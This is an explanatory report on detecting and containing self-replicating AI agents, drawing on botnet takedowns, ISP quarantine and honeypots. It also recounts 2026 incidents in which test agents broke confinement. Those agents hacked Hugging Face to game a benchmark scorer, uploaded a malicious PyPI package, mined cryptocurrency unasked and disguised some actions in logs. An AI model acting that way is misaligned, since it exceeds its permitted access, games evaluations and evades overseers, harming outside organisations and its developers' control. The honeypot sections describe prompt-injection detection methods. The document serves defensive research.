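Mirai scanned the internet for devices that still had factory-set passwords, logged in, and used each one to look for more. Someone who spots an infected device's internet address usually can't tell who owns the device, but the owner's internet service provider (ISP) can. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) found that about 88% of the addresses of infected devices belonged to home broadband providers.

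Researchers ran a randomized trial with a European ISP that had several million customers. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, sent the ISP a daily list of infected addresses. From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers assigned 123 newly listed customers to three groups. The ISP put 40 in quarantine, sent 40 only an email, and told the other 43 nothing for 14 days.

Quarantine blocked all access except to 41 approved websites, such as webmail, online banking and sites with clean-up tools. Customers who tried to open any other page saw a notice that they had a Mirai infection. The ISP did not know which device was infected, so it advised customers to find their connected devices, change the passwords, restart everything and reset the router. Customers could restore their own connection by filling in a form about what they had done, but those who were quarantined repeatedly lost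 this option. They could also ask the ISP's staff for help or wait 30 days for automatic release.

The table includes three groups outside the randomized trial, which the researchers observed for comparison.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notification | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
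| Not randomized: quarantine with an older notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Not randomized: customers of a cheaper brand, no notification | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Not randomized: business customers, no notification | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

The researchers counted a customer as clean only if none of three monitoring systems detected the infection again in the 21 days after the trial period. The groups were small, so the rough 95% interval for the benefit of quarantine over no notification is wide, from 3 to 33 percentage points. Emailing customers made no measurable difference, and half of the interviewees in that group did not remember receiving an email.

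Cleaning devices faster may matter as much as cleaning a larger share of them. If infections end at a constant rate and cleaned devices stay clean, cutting the median infection time from 66 hours to 26 lowers R by about 60%.

### Why most infections ended without help

Mirai usually ran only in a device's working memory, which a restart clears. Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices in a laboratory, and restarting them removed Mirai from all seven. Customers who unplugged a camera or switched off a video recorder therefore removed the infection without knowing it. Among customers who were not notified, 37% of infections appeared only once or twice and vanished within an hour. Business customers probably restart their devices less often, which would explain why their infections lasted much longer.

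A restart doesn't change the password that let Mirai in. When the researchers reconnected the seven devices to the internet, Mirai reinfected six of them, in average times ranging from 2 to 47 minutes. But among the 97 customers who had received the older notice, only five had another infection in the next five months. Many had done more than restart a device. About 40% of quarantined customers told the ISP they had disconnected one, and resetting a router can close openings to the internet. But most infections in the group without notification also did not return for at least 21 days, and Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for that.

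Customers could clear an infection without understanding it. Roughly a third of those in quarantine ran a virus scanner on a computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. They took longer than the others, but about 90% of them were clean within two weeks, perhaps because many also unplugged a device.

The 74% removal rate without notification probably would not carry over to AI replicators. A replicator that has spent hours copying gigabytes of weights has good reason to save them to permanent storage and restart whenever the device does. Kimwolf already restarts with the device. QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed*, an analysis by a Chinese security company's research lab, describes an Android component that launches the malware each time the device starts. Permanently unplugging a device or cutting off its connection would still work against such software.

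### What quarantine missed and what it cost

The 92% applies only to infections that someone reported to the ISP. On a typical day, Shadowserver listed about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers saw in the ISP's network through a broader monitoring system. Mirai was also unusually easy to recognize, because it scanned constantly and left a distinctive mark in the messages it sent. An agent that copies itself once every few days would be much harder for an ISP to notice. But an ISP that does notice one can cut off the connection without knowing what the software is or how it works.

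Quarantine was also hard on some customers. Of the 137 people whom the ISP quarantined during the trial and the months before it, 22 said they could not work, 14 complained about the disruption, and six threatened to cancel their contracts. Some ran small businesses from home and lost money. A milder quarantine could block only harmful destinations, but an ISP would need to know them in advance.

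An ISP has to pay staff and handle angry customers, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere whom the botnet would have attacked. Çetin and colleagues report that only a fraction of ISPs had such a system, and suggest that governments may have to make ISPs partly liable for infections on their networks. Partial liability seems necessary for AI replicators too, since ISPs would have no stronger commercial reason to deal with them than they had to deal with Mirai.

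### How defenders found and disrupted Kimwolf

Kimwolf appeared around August 2025 as an Android offshoot of Aisuru, an older botnet. By mid-October it had about 800,000 devices, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. On October 24, XLab received a sample of the malware from a partner. The domain that infected devices contacted for instructions was then second in a popularity ranking by the internet company Cloudflare, and a week later it overtook Google. Kimwolf had been spreading for about two months before it became this conspicuous. A population of agents with no common address to contact would not show up in such a ranking, however large it was.

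Krebs on Security's *The Kimwolf Botnet is Stalking Your Local Network* (2026) reports that the security company Synthient counted more than two million infected devices by January. Two-thirds were Android TV boxes with no built-in security. Many were behind home routers, which people expect to keep intruders out. Kimwolf got past the routers through residential proxy services, which rent out home internet connections so that customers' traffic appears to come from a house. A device that runs proxy software is already inside the home network, and Kimwolf used it to reach other devices there. The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet Infects Over 2 Million Devices via Exposed ADB* (2026) reports that one large proxy company, IPIDEA, blocked this route on December 27 by changing its own service, so TV box owners didn't have to do anything.

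Other defenders targeted the control servers. The network company Lumen began discarding all traffic to them in October and blocked more than 550 over four months. The operators restored service within hours, so Lumen had to keep finding and blocking new servers.

At the start of December, XLab sinkholed part of the botnet, which means it took over a domain that infected devices contacted for orders. The devices then received no harmful orders through that domain, and XLab could count them. On December 4, XLab saw connections from 1.83 million internet addresses. Someone else had disabled several of Kimwolf's other control domains that day, and many devices switched to the one XLab held.

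The number is only a rough guide to how many devices were infected, because home internet addresses change and people switch off their TV boxes. XLab's daily count later fell to about 200,000 because the operators had replaced the list of control domains in the malware, and most devices no longer contacted XLab. The drop does not mean that anyone cleaned the other 1.6 million.

The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that on March 19, 2026, authorities seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure used by Kimwolf and three other botnets. Canadian and German police targeted the people who ran the botnets. More than twenty companies and other organizations helped, including Amazon Web Services, Google and PayPal. The four botnets together had over three million devices, but the statement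 gives no separate figure for Kimwolf.

The operation's stated purpose was to disrupt the botnets' communications, prevent new infections and limit attacks. The U.S. Justice Department did not claim to have removed malware from any device, nor did it estimate how many remained infected. Disrupting communications can still be a success against an ordinary botnet, because an infected device does little harm without orders, but an AI agent that makes its own decisions would keep operating without them.

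### How Kimwolf came back

The operators had started preparing for such a seizure in December. XLab's timeline shows how quickly they responded to losing control domains:

- December 4: someone disabled a control domain.
- December 6: a new sample had six new domains.
- December 10: someone disabled a new domain.
- December 11: another sample had yet another domain.
- December 12: the operators moved the control address to the Ethereum Name Service, a directory stored on a blockchain, and left a message claiming to have hundreds of servers.

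Investigators can ask the company that registered an ordinary domain to hand it over, but no company can hand over an entry on the blockchain. Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7*, a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a new version of the malware that looks up its orders through such an entry. If the lookup fails, the malware contacts a server through Tor, a network that hides where servers are. Unit 42 found this version on February 3, six weeks before the seizure, so a replacement was already running when police took the older infrastructure.

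In May, police arrested a Canadian man accused of running the botnet, and he was later extradited to the United States. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* says it is unclear whether the same people made the new version. Neither report gives the new version's size, so Kimwolf's return is good evidence that its control system survived, but not that the botnet has regained two million devices.

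Lumen measured the recovery of IPIDEA, the proxy company, more precisely. Google disrupted IPIDEA's network in late January 2026. According to Lumen's *Symbiotic parasites*, the network was working again within hours but had about 25% fewer devices for months. It passed its size before the disruption in early July. IPIDEA recovered quickly partly because proxy companies resell access to one another's devices, so it could use other networks while it rebuilt its own.

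Operators also learned from attacks on their competitors. About a month after the IPIDEA disruption, the operators of a network called G3Proxy moved its control servers from mostly American to entirely Chinese addresses. Agents that exchange information could similarly prepare for a defense that has so far been used only against other populations.

Faster seizures help, at least for a time. After the US government seized two domains from LummaC2, a service for stealing passwords and other data, LummaC2's administrators announced three replacements the next day. The government seized those a day later, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department seizes domains behind major information stealing malware operation* (2025). Few investigators could keep up this pace against many botnets at once.

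### Removal by court order and forced update

Police can sometimes remove malware from a device without the owner's help. PlugX, a spying tool that the US government links to hackers backed by China, includes a command to delete itself. The French security company Sekoia took over an address from which one version of PlugX received orders and worked out how to send that command. The FBI tested the command, obtained nine warrants and sent it to infected computers in the United States. By January 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks.

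The legal basis was Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Federal judges can normally authorize searches only within their own district. Since December 2016, the rule has allowed one judge to authorize remote searches of hacked computers across the country if the computers are in at least five districts. The FBI did not need the owners' consent, and notified them afterward through their ISPs.

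This method would have had two problems with Kimwolf. The malware runs commands only if they carry the operators' cryptographic signature, so defenders who hold a control domain can't tell devices to delete it. The warrants also cover only computers in the United States, where XLab found fewer than 10% of Kimwolf's addresses. Brazil and India had larger shares, and police there would have needed their own legal authority.

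Forced updates don't need a command that the malware obeys, because they come through the manufacturer's or ISP's own update system. In November 2016, a Mirai variant knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline. The company supplied new router software, which the routers installed when customers restarted them. But the makers of cheap TV boxes often provide no updates, and updates can break working devices. A manufacturer may also be responsible for the malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) reports that a Chinese company, Videostrong, deliberately built a backdoor into its TV boxes and profited from it.

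### Which tools need a server or a signature

The table shows what each tool depended on in these cases and how it might work against adaptive agents. A signature here means a fixed pattern that identifies the malware, not a cryptographic signature.

| Tool | Central control server needed? | Fixed signature needed? | Likely use against adaptive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing or blocking servers | Yes | Not to block them, though it helps to find them | Only if agents share a server, such as one that runs their model |
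| Sinkholing | Usually | Yes, a known way of communicating | Counting and isolating agents that rely on fixed contacts |
| ISP quarantine | No | No, if behavior gives the infection away | Good once an ISP knows which connection to cut |
| Forced update | No | No, if it repairs a flaw | Closes one route into a device |
| Court-authorized removal | Yes, for PlugX | Yes, a command or file that police recognize | Poor unless copies share a weakness |

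Defenders can sinkhole a botnet even if it has no central server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected computers pass orders directly to one another. Defenders can pose as peers and fill the computers' contact lists with addresses they control. The U.S. Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes such an operation against Sality, a botnet that had existed since 2003. CrowdStrike, a security company, carried out the sinkholing at the end of August 2026, and Shadowserver is helping ISPs notify the owners of infected computers. The statement gives no count of infected or cleaned computers.

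The operation is encouraging because Sality had no single server to seize. But its computers found peers by a fixed method, whereas agents could change how they contact one another or have no contact at all. Isolated agents would be hard to sinkhole, though they also could not share what they learned about the defenses.

Some agent populations depend on something that works like a control server, such as a personality self-replicator's model provider or the separate server that ran GLM-5.2 in Anthropic's test. A small model that runs entirely on household devices has no such dependency. Defenders would then rely mainly on quarantine and repair, neither of which works on every home at once.

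### Rules that shrink the pool of devices

Removing malware does not end the problem while millions of devices can still be infected. Çetin and colleagues expected poorly secured devices to keep flooding the market because regulation was weak. Several governments have since adopted rules for manufacturers. Since April 2024, the United Kingdom has banned default passwords that are easy to guess or the same on every device. Manufacturers must also provide a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring secure default settings and security updates for a product's expected period of use, usually at least five years. Most of its requirements are due to apply from December 2027.

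The British password ban targets the weakness that Mirai used. It may do less against Kimwolf, because at least 67% of Kimwolf's devices had the same open debugging port as the nodes in Anthropic's experiment. The European requirement for secure defaults should cover that port. Kimwolf would have lost its easiest route to those devices if they had all been shipped with the port closed.

There is little direct evidence that these laws reduce infections. The main European duties have not started, and a fall in infections after the British law could have other causes, such as a police operation or a botnet's move to different devices. The best support comes from one camera in Çetin and colleagues' laboratory, which refused further login attempts for 30 minutes after a failed one. Mirai did not reinfect it in 48 hours of exposure but quickly reinfected the six other devices. This is only one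 device, and an agent could wait 30 minutes and try again, but the result suggests that a simple design choice can defeat software that relies on rapid guessing.

Rules for new products also take years to have their full effect. If households keep TV boxes for seven years and replace them at a steady rate, a perfectly enforced rule would cover only about 43% of boxes after three years. Updates and quarantine would have to deal with the rest.

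Enforcement is hardest for the worst products. Krebs on Security describes TV boxes that cost $40 to $400 and are sold under many brand names by third-party merchants on Amazon, Best Buy, Newegg and Walmart. Regulators would struggle to pursue each manufacturer, but they could make the marketplaces responsible for what they sell. This would let regulators restrict unsafe devices by focusing on a few large retailers.

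Videostrong's case shows why regulators can't rely on manufacturers to certify their own security. On November 2, 2026, Google and its partners announced that they had dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million of the company's boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that Google also ended its relationship with the company and took legal action against the domains and servers that controlled the boxes. A company that installs malware on purpose would also be willing to sign a false declaration, so regulators would have to buy boxes and test them. Even with testing, the British law covers only consumer products and not GPU servers, which would be worth far more to a replicator.

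## The 2026 breaches by AI agents: who noticed, and how late

Quarantine and repair can start only after someone notices an infection. In 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be confined to tests and training runs broke into outside organizations. The investigations that followed were the first to measure how long such agents went undetected, which ranged from about two days to about seven months. These agents all ran on their developers' computers, so none belonged to a feral population, but several operated for a long time without the developer knowing.

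### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, both without the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests. Each agent was supposed to work alone and to reach the internet only through an internal service that supplied software packages.

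For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They reported that on the evening of July 8, one agent found a way to leave messages where the others could read them, and more than 50 agents joined within hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

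Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that no model has ever solved 198 (22%) of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages. The agents therefore looked for other ways to get a passing score. Hugging Face believes that they broke in to steal the answers, whereas METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

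Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to contain benchmark problems and solutions. The damage was small for an intrusion this deep, mostly because the agents were looking for something specific.

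### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The technical report gives the dates:

- Around May 26: an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- June 27: a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not have to stop.
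- July 5: after the agents had overloaded the package service and caused an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it.
- July 7: OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- July 8: agents reached the internet again, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

OpenAI's monitoring worked quickly in June, raising an alert only a day after the agents had taken control of the package service. But a fast alert is of little use if the person who receives it does not recognize how serious it is, and OpenAI's response was much weaker than its monitoring. OpenAI let the test continue after the alert, resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after it discovered the takeover, and began to shut ExploitGym down for good only on July 19, 22 days after the alert. The responders in June had also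 worked out that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know this.

### How Hugging Face noticed

The agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face production server early on Saturday, July 11. Later that day they began to run their own commands, and in under 13 hours they went from one server to administrator access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face ended the intrusion on Monday, July 13. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC, about 58 hours after the first theft of secrets, when the security team had already cut off network access.

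Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to monitoring software that uses AI to connect separate warning signs. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the full timeline by the technology company noze, says that several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody combined them in time. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the breach, adds in an article for SANS, a security training institute, that the early probes were each too minor to trigger an escalation.

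The weekend may have made the delay worse. According to noze, 44% of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions happened that Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that serious alerts did not reliably do so before.

### How OpenAI learned that it was the source

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, it knew the attacker was a system of AI agents but not which model they used or who was running them. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

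On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems, which the agents were by then attacking. Staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two of the credentials because its attacker had stolen them. It had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favorite detail.

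In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally." The July 19 alert was internal, but it concerned a different attack and came six days after Hugging Face had expelled the agents. OpenAI connected the two attacks only because each company held part of the evidence. If the agents had not gone on to attack OpenAI's own systems, or had stored the credentials somewhere else, the source might have remained unknown for much longer.

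### How the agents were stopped

Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used, replaced the stolen credentials and, according to Lee, rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. These measures ended the attack on Hugging Face, but only OpenAI could stop the agents from acting elsewhere. It blocked the benchmark on July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights. On July 29, it found and shut down one more version that had been receiving little traffic.

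Part of the attack seems to have ended without any defensive action. METR found that many of the agents' runs, including large parts of two groups that had started at different times, stopped early on July 12, but it could not determine why. Test runs eventually finish, whereas a feral agent would continue as long as it had computing power, so an attack by feral agents might not have slowed before Hugging Face intervened.

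### Detection delays in other incidents

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations in three incidents, the earliest in April. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it realized that the search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

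Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The result is reassuring, but it depends on Claude's ability to recognize misconduct by other Claude models, and the first search had also relied on AI.

All four incidents happened in exercises where Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

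Mythos 5 first needed an email address to register with PyPI, and getting one required a phone number. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to pay for a number, but failed. This delayed the model until it found a free, disposable email service that didn't require a phone number and that PyPI had not blocked.

In another case, an OpenAI agent gained access in June to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government in September.

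| Incident | Access began | Who noticed | When | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's servers | July 11 | Hugging Face, the victim | By July 13 | Two days |
| The same agents' internet access | July 8 | OpenAI, the developer | July 19 | Eleven and a half days |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI, the developer | August | One to three months |
| First three Claude incidents | April or later | Anthropic, the developer | By July 30 | Up to almost four months |
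| Fourth Claude incident | January | Anthropic, the developer | August | About seven months |

Hugging Face, the only victim in the table that discovered its breach itself, was the fastest to notice. The attack on it was unusually large and noisy, while each Claude incident involved one agent at a time, so its speed does not show that victims generally notice faster than developers. The table omits undiscovered breaches, so the typical delay is probably longer than these cases suggest.

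Outside testers can also report incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute reported one from its own testing of Mythos 5, and Anthropic plans to examine that incident separately.

An earlier case at Alibaba is closer to what a hosting company might see. While a team there was training an agent model called ROME, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. When the alerts kept returning, the team compared the alert times with the agent's action log and found that the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted GPUs from training to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to.

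The firewall could raise an alert without identifying an AI agent as the source, so a similar one could flag a feral agent's traffic. But the explanation for the alert came from the training records. A hosting company would have had the alert but not the records, and might have treated the incident as ordinary theft of computing power, though closing the account would still have been the right response.

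### What these delays would mean for a growing population

None of these agents copied itself to outside computers, so the incidents show only how long a breach can go unnoticed. A population that doubled every 2.8 days, as in the earlier invented example, would almost double in the 58 hours between the first theft of secrets and the end of the intrusion at Hugging Face. It would grow about 17-fold in the eleven and a half days before OpenAI's alert. After two months, the number of suitable machines would probably limit the population more than the detection delay would.

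A growing population would also give defenders more chances to notice it. If each copy had a 0.5% chance of discovery per day, independently of the others, a single copy would probably survive for months. A population of about 140 copies would have an even chance of being noticed each day, and a population that started with one copy and doubled every 2.8 days would reach that size in about 20 days. But the defenders would have found only one of the 140 copies, and they might not know the others existed.

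### An owner who could pull the plug

The developer still possessed the model at the end of all these incidents. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, calls the agents in the Hugging Face attack rogue but not sovereign, because they acted on the internet while their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, and they did not try to copy the weights or obtain replacement computing power. As a last resort, someone could have found the machines and cut the electricity.

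OpenAI was able to stop its agents but did not know about the attack. For eleven days, the agents had no more supervision on the internet than a feral population would have. Once OpenAI knew, it could halt the tests within hours and search for every remaining version of the model, whereas Hugging Face could only remove the agents from its own systems.

If the weights had left the developers' computers, investigators would have lost the agents' transcripts as well as the ability to shut the agents down. METR's figures come from transcripts and messages that OpenAI had stored. Anthropic still had the transcripts of a seven-month-old incident, so it could find the incident and tell the victims what had happened. A weight-based replicator would have no owner with such an archive. Of the discoveries in the table, only Hugging Face's could still have happened in the same way.

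During the response, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs without OpenAI's help, from an outside server the agents had used as a base, and used them to reconstruct most of the attack. The logs showed what the agents had done but not whose agents they were. With a feral population, similar evidence might lead investigators to other victims or to rented servers, but it would not lead to anyone who could shut the whole population down.

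A personality self-replicator would fall somewhere in between. Its model provider could cut off its access and, if the provider had kept past requests, search them for related agents. The provider's position would be similar to Anthropic's, but it would have to find the agent among millions of paying customers, without knowing in advance which activity came from a dangerous test.

The records may also be less trustworthy outside a developer's control. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors rely on. A feral agent with full control of its machine could edit or delete the logs stored there, so investigators would need records kept elsewhere, such as a network provider's traffic records.

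### Were these failures of ordinary security?

Misra and Guerrero-Saade, two commentators on the breaches, see them as failures of ordinary security. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes a similar view of the Hugging Face attack. On this view, the attacker used existing methods with new speed and independence. The SANS piece attributes much of the damage to exposed credentials and recommends familiar remedies, such as giving each account only the access it needs and replacing credentials often.

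Several problems behind the 2026 breaches could have been fixed with existing technology. The agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own website. Noze describes a configuration error that gave an internal account administrator rights over several groups of servers, which turned a limited intrusion into a serious one. At OpenAI, people saw the warnings and let the test continue. The Claude incidents began with an internet connection that should have been closed.

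The argument is weaker for flaws the agents discovered themselves. They repeatedly broke through OpenAI's package service using flaws that its developer, JFrog, did not know about. After OpenAI repaired the service in July, the agents found another way out in about two days. Repairs that would normally stop an intruder for months may not last long against hundreds of agents that share what they find. OpenAI also blames the models' behavior, since training had sometimes rewarded them for getting around restrictions.

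The argument's most useful point for ecosystem defenses is that exposed credentials can be removed without first identifying any agent that might use them. Any agent can use these credentials, just as it can use an unprotected TV box. Hugging Face could search its public datasets for its own customers' credentials and cancel any it finds. Other services could do the same, and websites that host text or code could warn those services about leaks. OpenAI's agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as May, two months before the attack, so there was time for a regular search to help.

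Such measures would reduce the number of easy targets but would not affect an agent that pays for the resources it uses. They would also protect companies with good security staff before small organizations and households. If ordinary failures are the main problem, a feral population could survive on the many systems whose owners never fix those failures.

### Reporting between companies and governments

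Hugging Face and OpenAI both disclosed what they knew fairly quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended and reported it to law enforcement, though Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noted that it was still unclear on July 29 whether and when the company had told the FBI. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public a day later.

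Other victims waited longer. On July 28, two weeks after the attack, OpenAI announced that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, and that it was still notifying the services' owners. The Australian government learned about the Medicare incident the month after OpenAI did. A delay that long could matter a great deal if an agent is spreading, because an organization has no reason to replace its credentials or search its systems until it receives a warning.

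For a feral population, reports would have to come mainly from victims and hosting companies. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source by comparing stolen credentials and the name of an outside account. Many victims could make the same comparison by sending such details to a shared center, which could warn other organizations whose credentials an agent had stolen. The center could send warnings before anyone had explained the agent's behavior. It would need to protect the reports, because a list of working credentials would be very valuable to an agent.

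The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of their agents' misbehavior and to investigate the most serious cases, ideally with independent researchers. METR's work at OpenAI is an early example, although OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR did not investigate how OpenAI handled the warnings. Anthropic has since given METR access to its staff and transcripts for at least eight weeks, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

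Relying on voluntary investigations can affect how findings are reported. METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. A legal duty to report would make access less dependent on a developer's goodwill. The law could set a short deadline for warning victims and a longer one for explaining what went wrong, since Anthropic wrote its first account quickly and later withdrew claims it had made there about what its models believed.

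The threat of prosecution could discourage early reporting. Schneier on Security asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. Charges might make developers more careful with dangerous tests, but they might also persuade a developer that discovers an old breach in its transcripts to keep quiet, unless the law treats prompt disclosure more leniently than concealment.

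## Honeypots and signed agents: telling rogue agents from ordinary traffic

A single feral agent that rents a small server or logs in with a stolen password would be much harder to notice than the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face. Defenders have tried setting up honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract intruders and record what they do. They have also tried having honest agents identify themselves, so that the rest stand out.

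### Palisade's decoy servers

Palisade Research, which later ran the replication experiment, set up one of the first honeypots for AI agents in 2024. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy servers that appeared to have weak security, at ten internet addresses in several countries. Some had web addresses that suggested government or defense work. In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts to break in, eight of which might have come from AI agents.

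Reworr and Volkov found those eight by planting instructions in the server's welcome message and in its replies to common commands, a technique called prompt injection. A language model reads whatever the server displays, while an ordinary attack script ignores it. A visitor that followed the instructions was probably not a script but could still be a person, so they also measured how quickly it answered. In their own tests, agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Speed alone would not have been enough, because most scripts replied just as fast.

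One visitor followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov suspect that it was a person. Judging by delay would also misclassify a slow agent as a person. At the 0.39 tokens a second that Anthropic measured on its TV boxes, a replicator would take about 51 seconds to write a 20-token command.

By December 2025, Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, only three of which had passed both tests. The 14 came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate agents. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) put total interactions at more than 21 million by early 2026, still with 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones.

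These counts suggest that autonomous hacking agents were rare among opportunistic attackers at the time. They are much weaker evidence about skilled attackers, who would have had little reason to attack such easy targets. The lack of new detections after December could also mean that newer agents had stopped following the planted instructions.

### Traps for newer agents

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, November 2026) supports part of that explanation. The researchers planted similar instructions on a decoy server and let five recent models attack it in 30 runs. Each agent was instructed to report which model it was, and none gave its true name. In all 21 runs where nothing else revealed the decoy, the agent recognized the text as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 of them it concluded that the server was a trap. But the agents sent something to the requested address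 27 times, so planted instructions may continue to reveal that an agent is present.

Pasquini and colleagues instead use a decoy that requires information as a normal condition of use. One of their decoys imitates a server that holds access keys for electrical substations. A visitor has to name its model to connect, and the server rejects placeholders and the names of retired models. The server also requires short pieces of writing, such as a risk assessment, before it provides the fake keys. Models differ in wording and in the details they include, so the writing is a second clue to the model's identity.

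With this decoy, the same five models gave their true names in 14 of 15 runs. In a larger laboratory test with 15 models and two decoys, the declared name and the writing together identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs. Another decoy used differences between harnesses, such as how long each waits for a slow reply, to identify the right one of four in 92% of runs.

The method is weaker against an agent that lies. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false name, 92% did. The classifier still identified the model from its writing in 77% of those runs, but the test covered only six models and one task, which the classifier had already seen. Across all 15 models, the classifier was right in only 36% to 54% of runs when it used the writing alone.

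A small trial on the open internet has recorded real attacks by agents, including one that used a model and harness not included in the laboratory tests, but Pasquini and colleagues say such findings are still sparse. Other decoy networks have caught AI-assisted attacks. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes what the company calls an AI-orchestrated campaign against the print-management software PaperCut, which its decoys observed on August 31, 2026. GreyNoise attributes the campaign to a probably Russian-speaking attacker, so those agents had an operator.

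Knowing which model an attacker uses would be most useful against a personality self-replicator. The decoy's owner could tell the model's provider when the attack happened, and the provider could search its records for the account behind it. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, knowing the model doesn't identify anyone who can stop it.

### Decoys that a feral agent would want

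Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys near the things a self-sustaining agent would need, such as GPU clusters, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. They consider such decoys one of the few possible early warnings of rogue agents. A decoy can be as simple as a fake password that alerts its owner when someone tries it.

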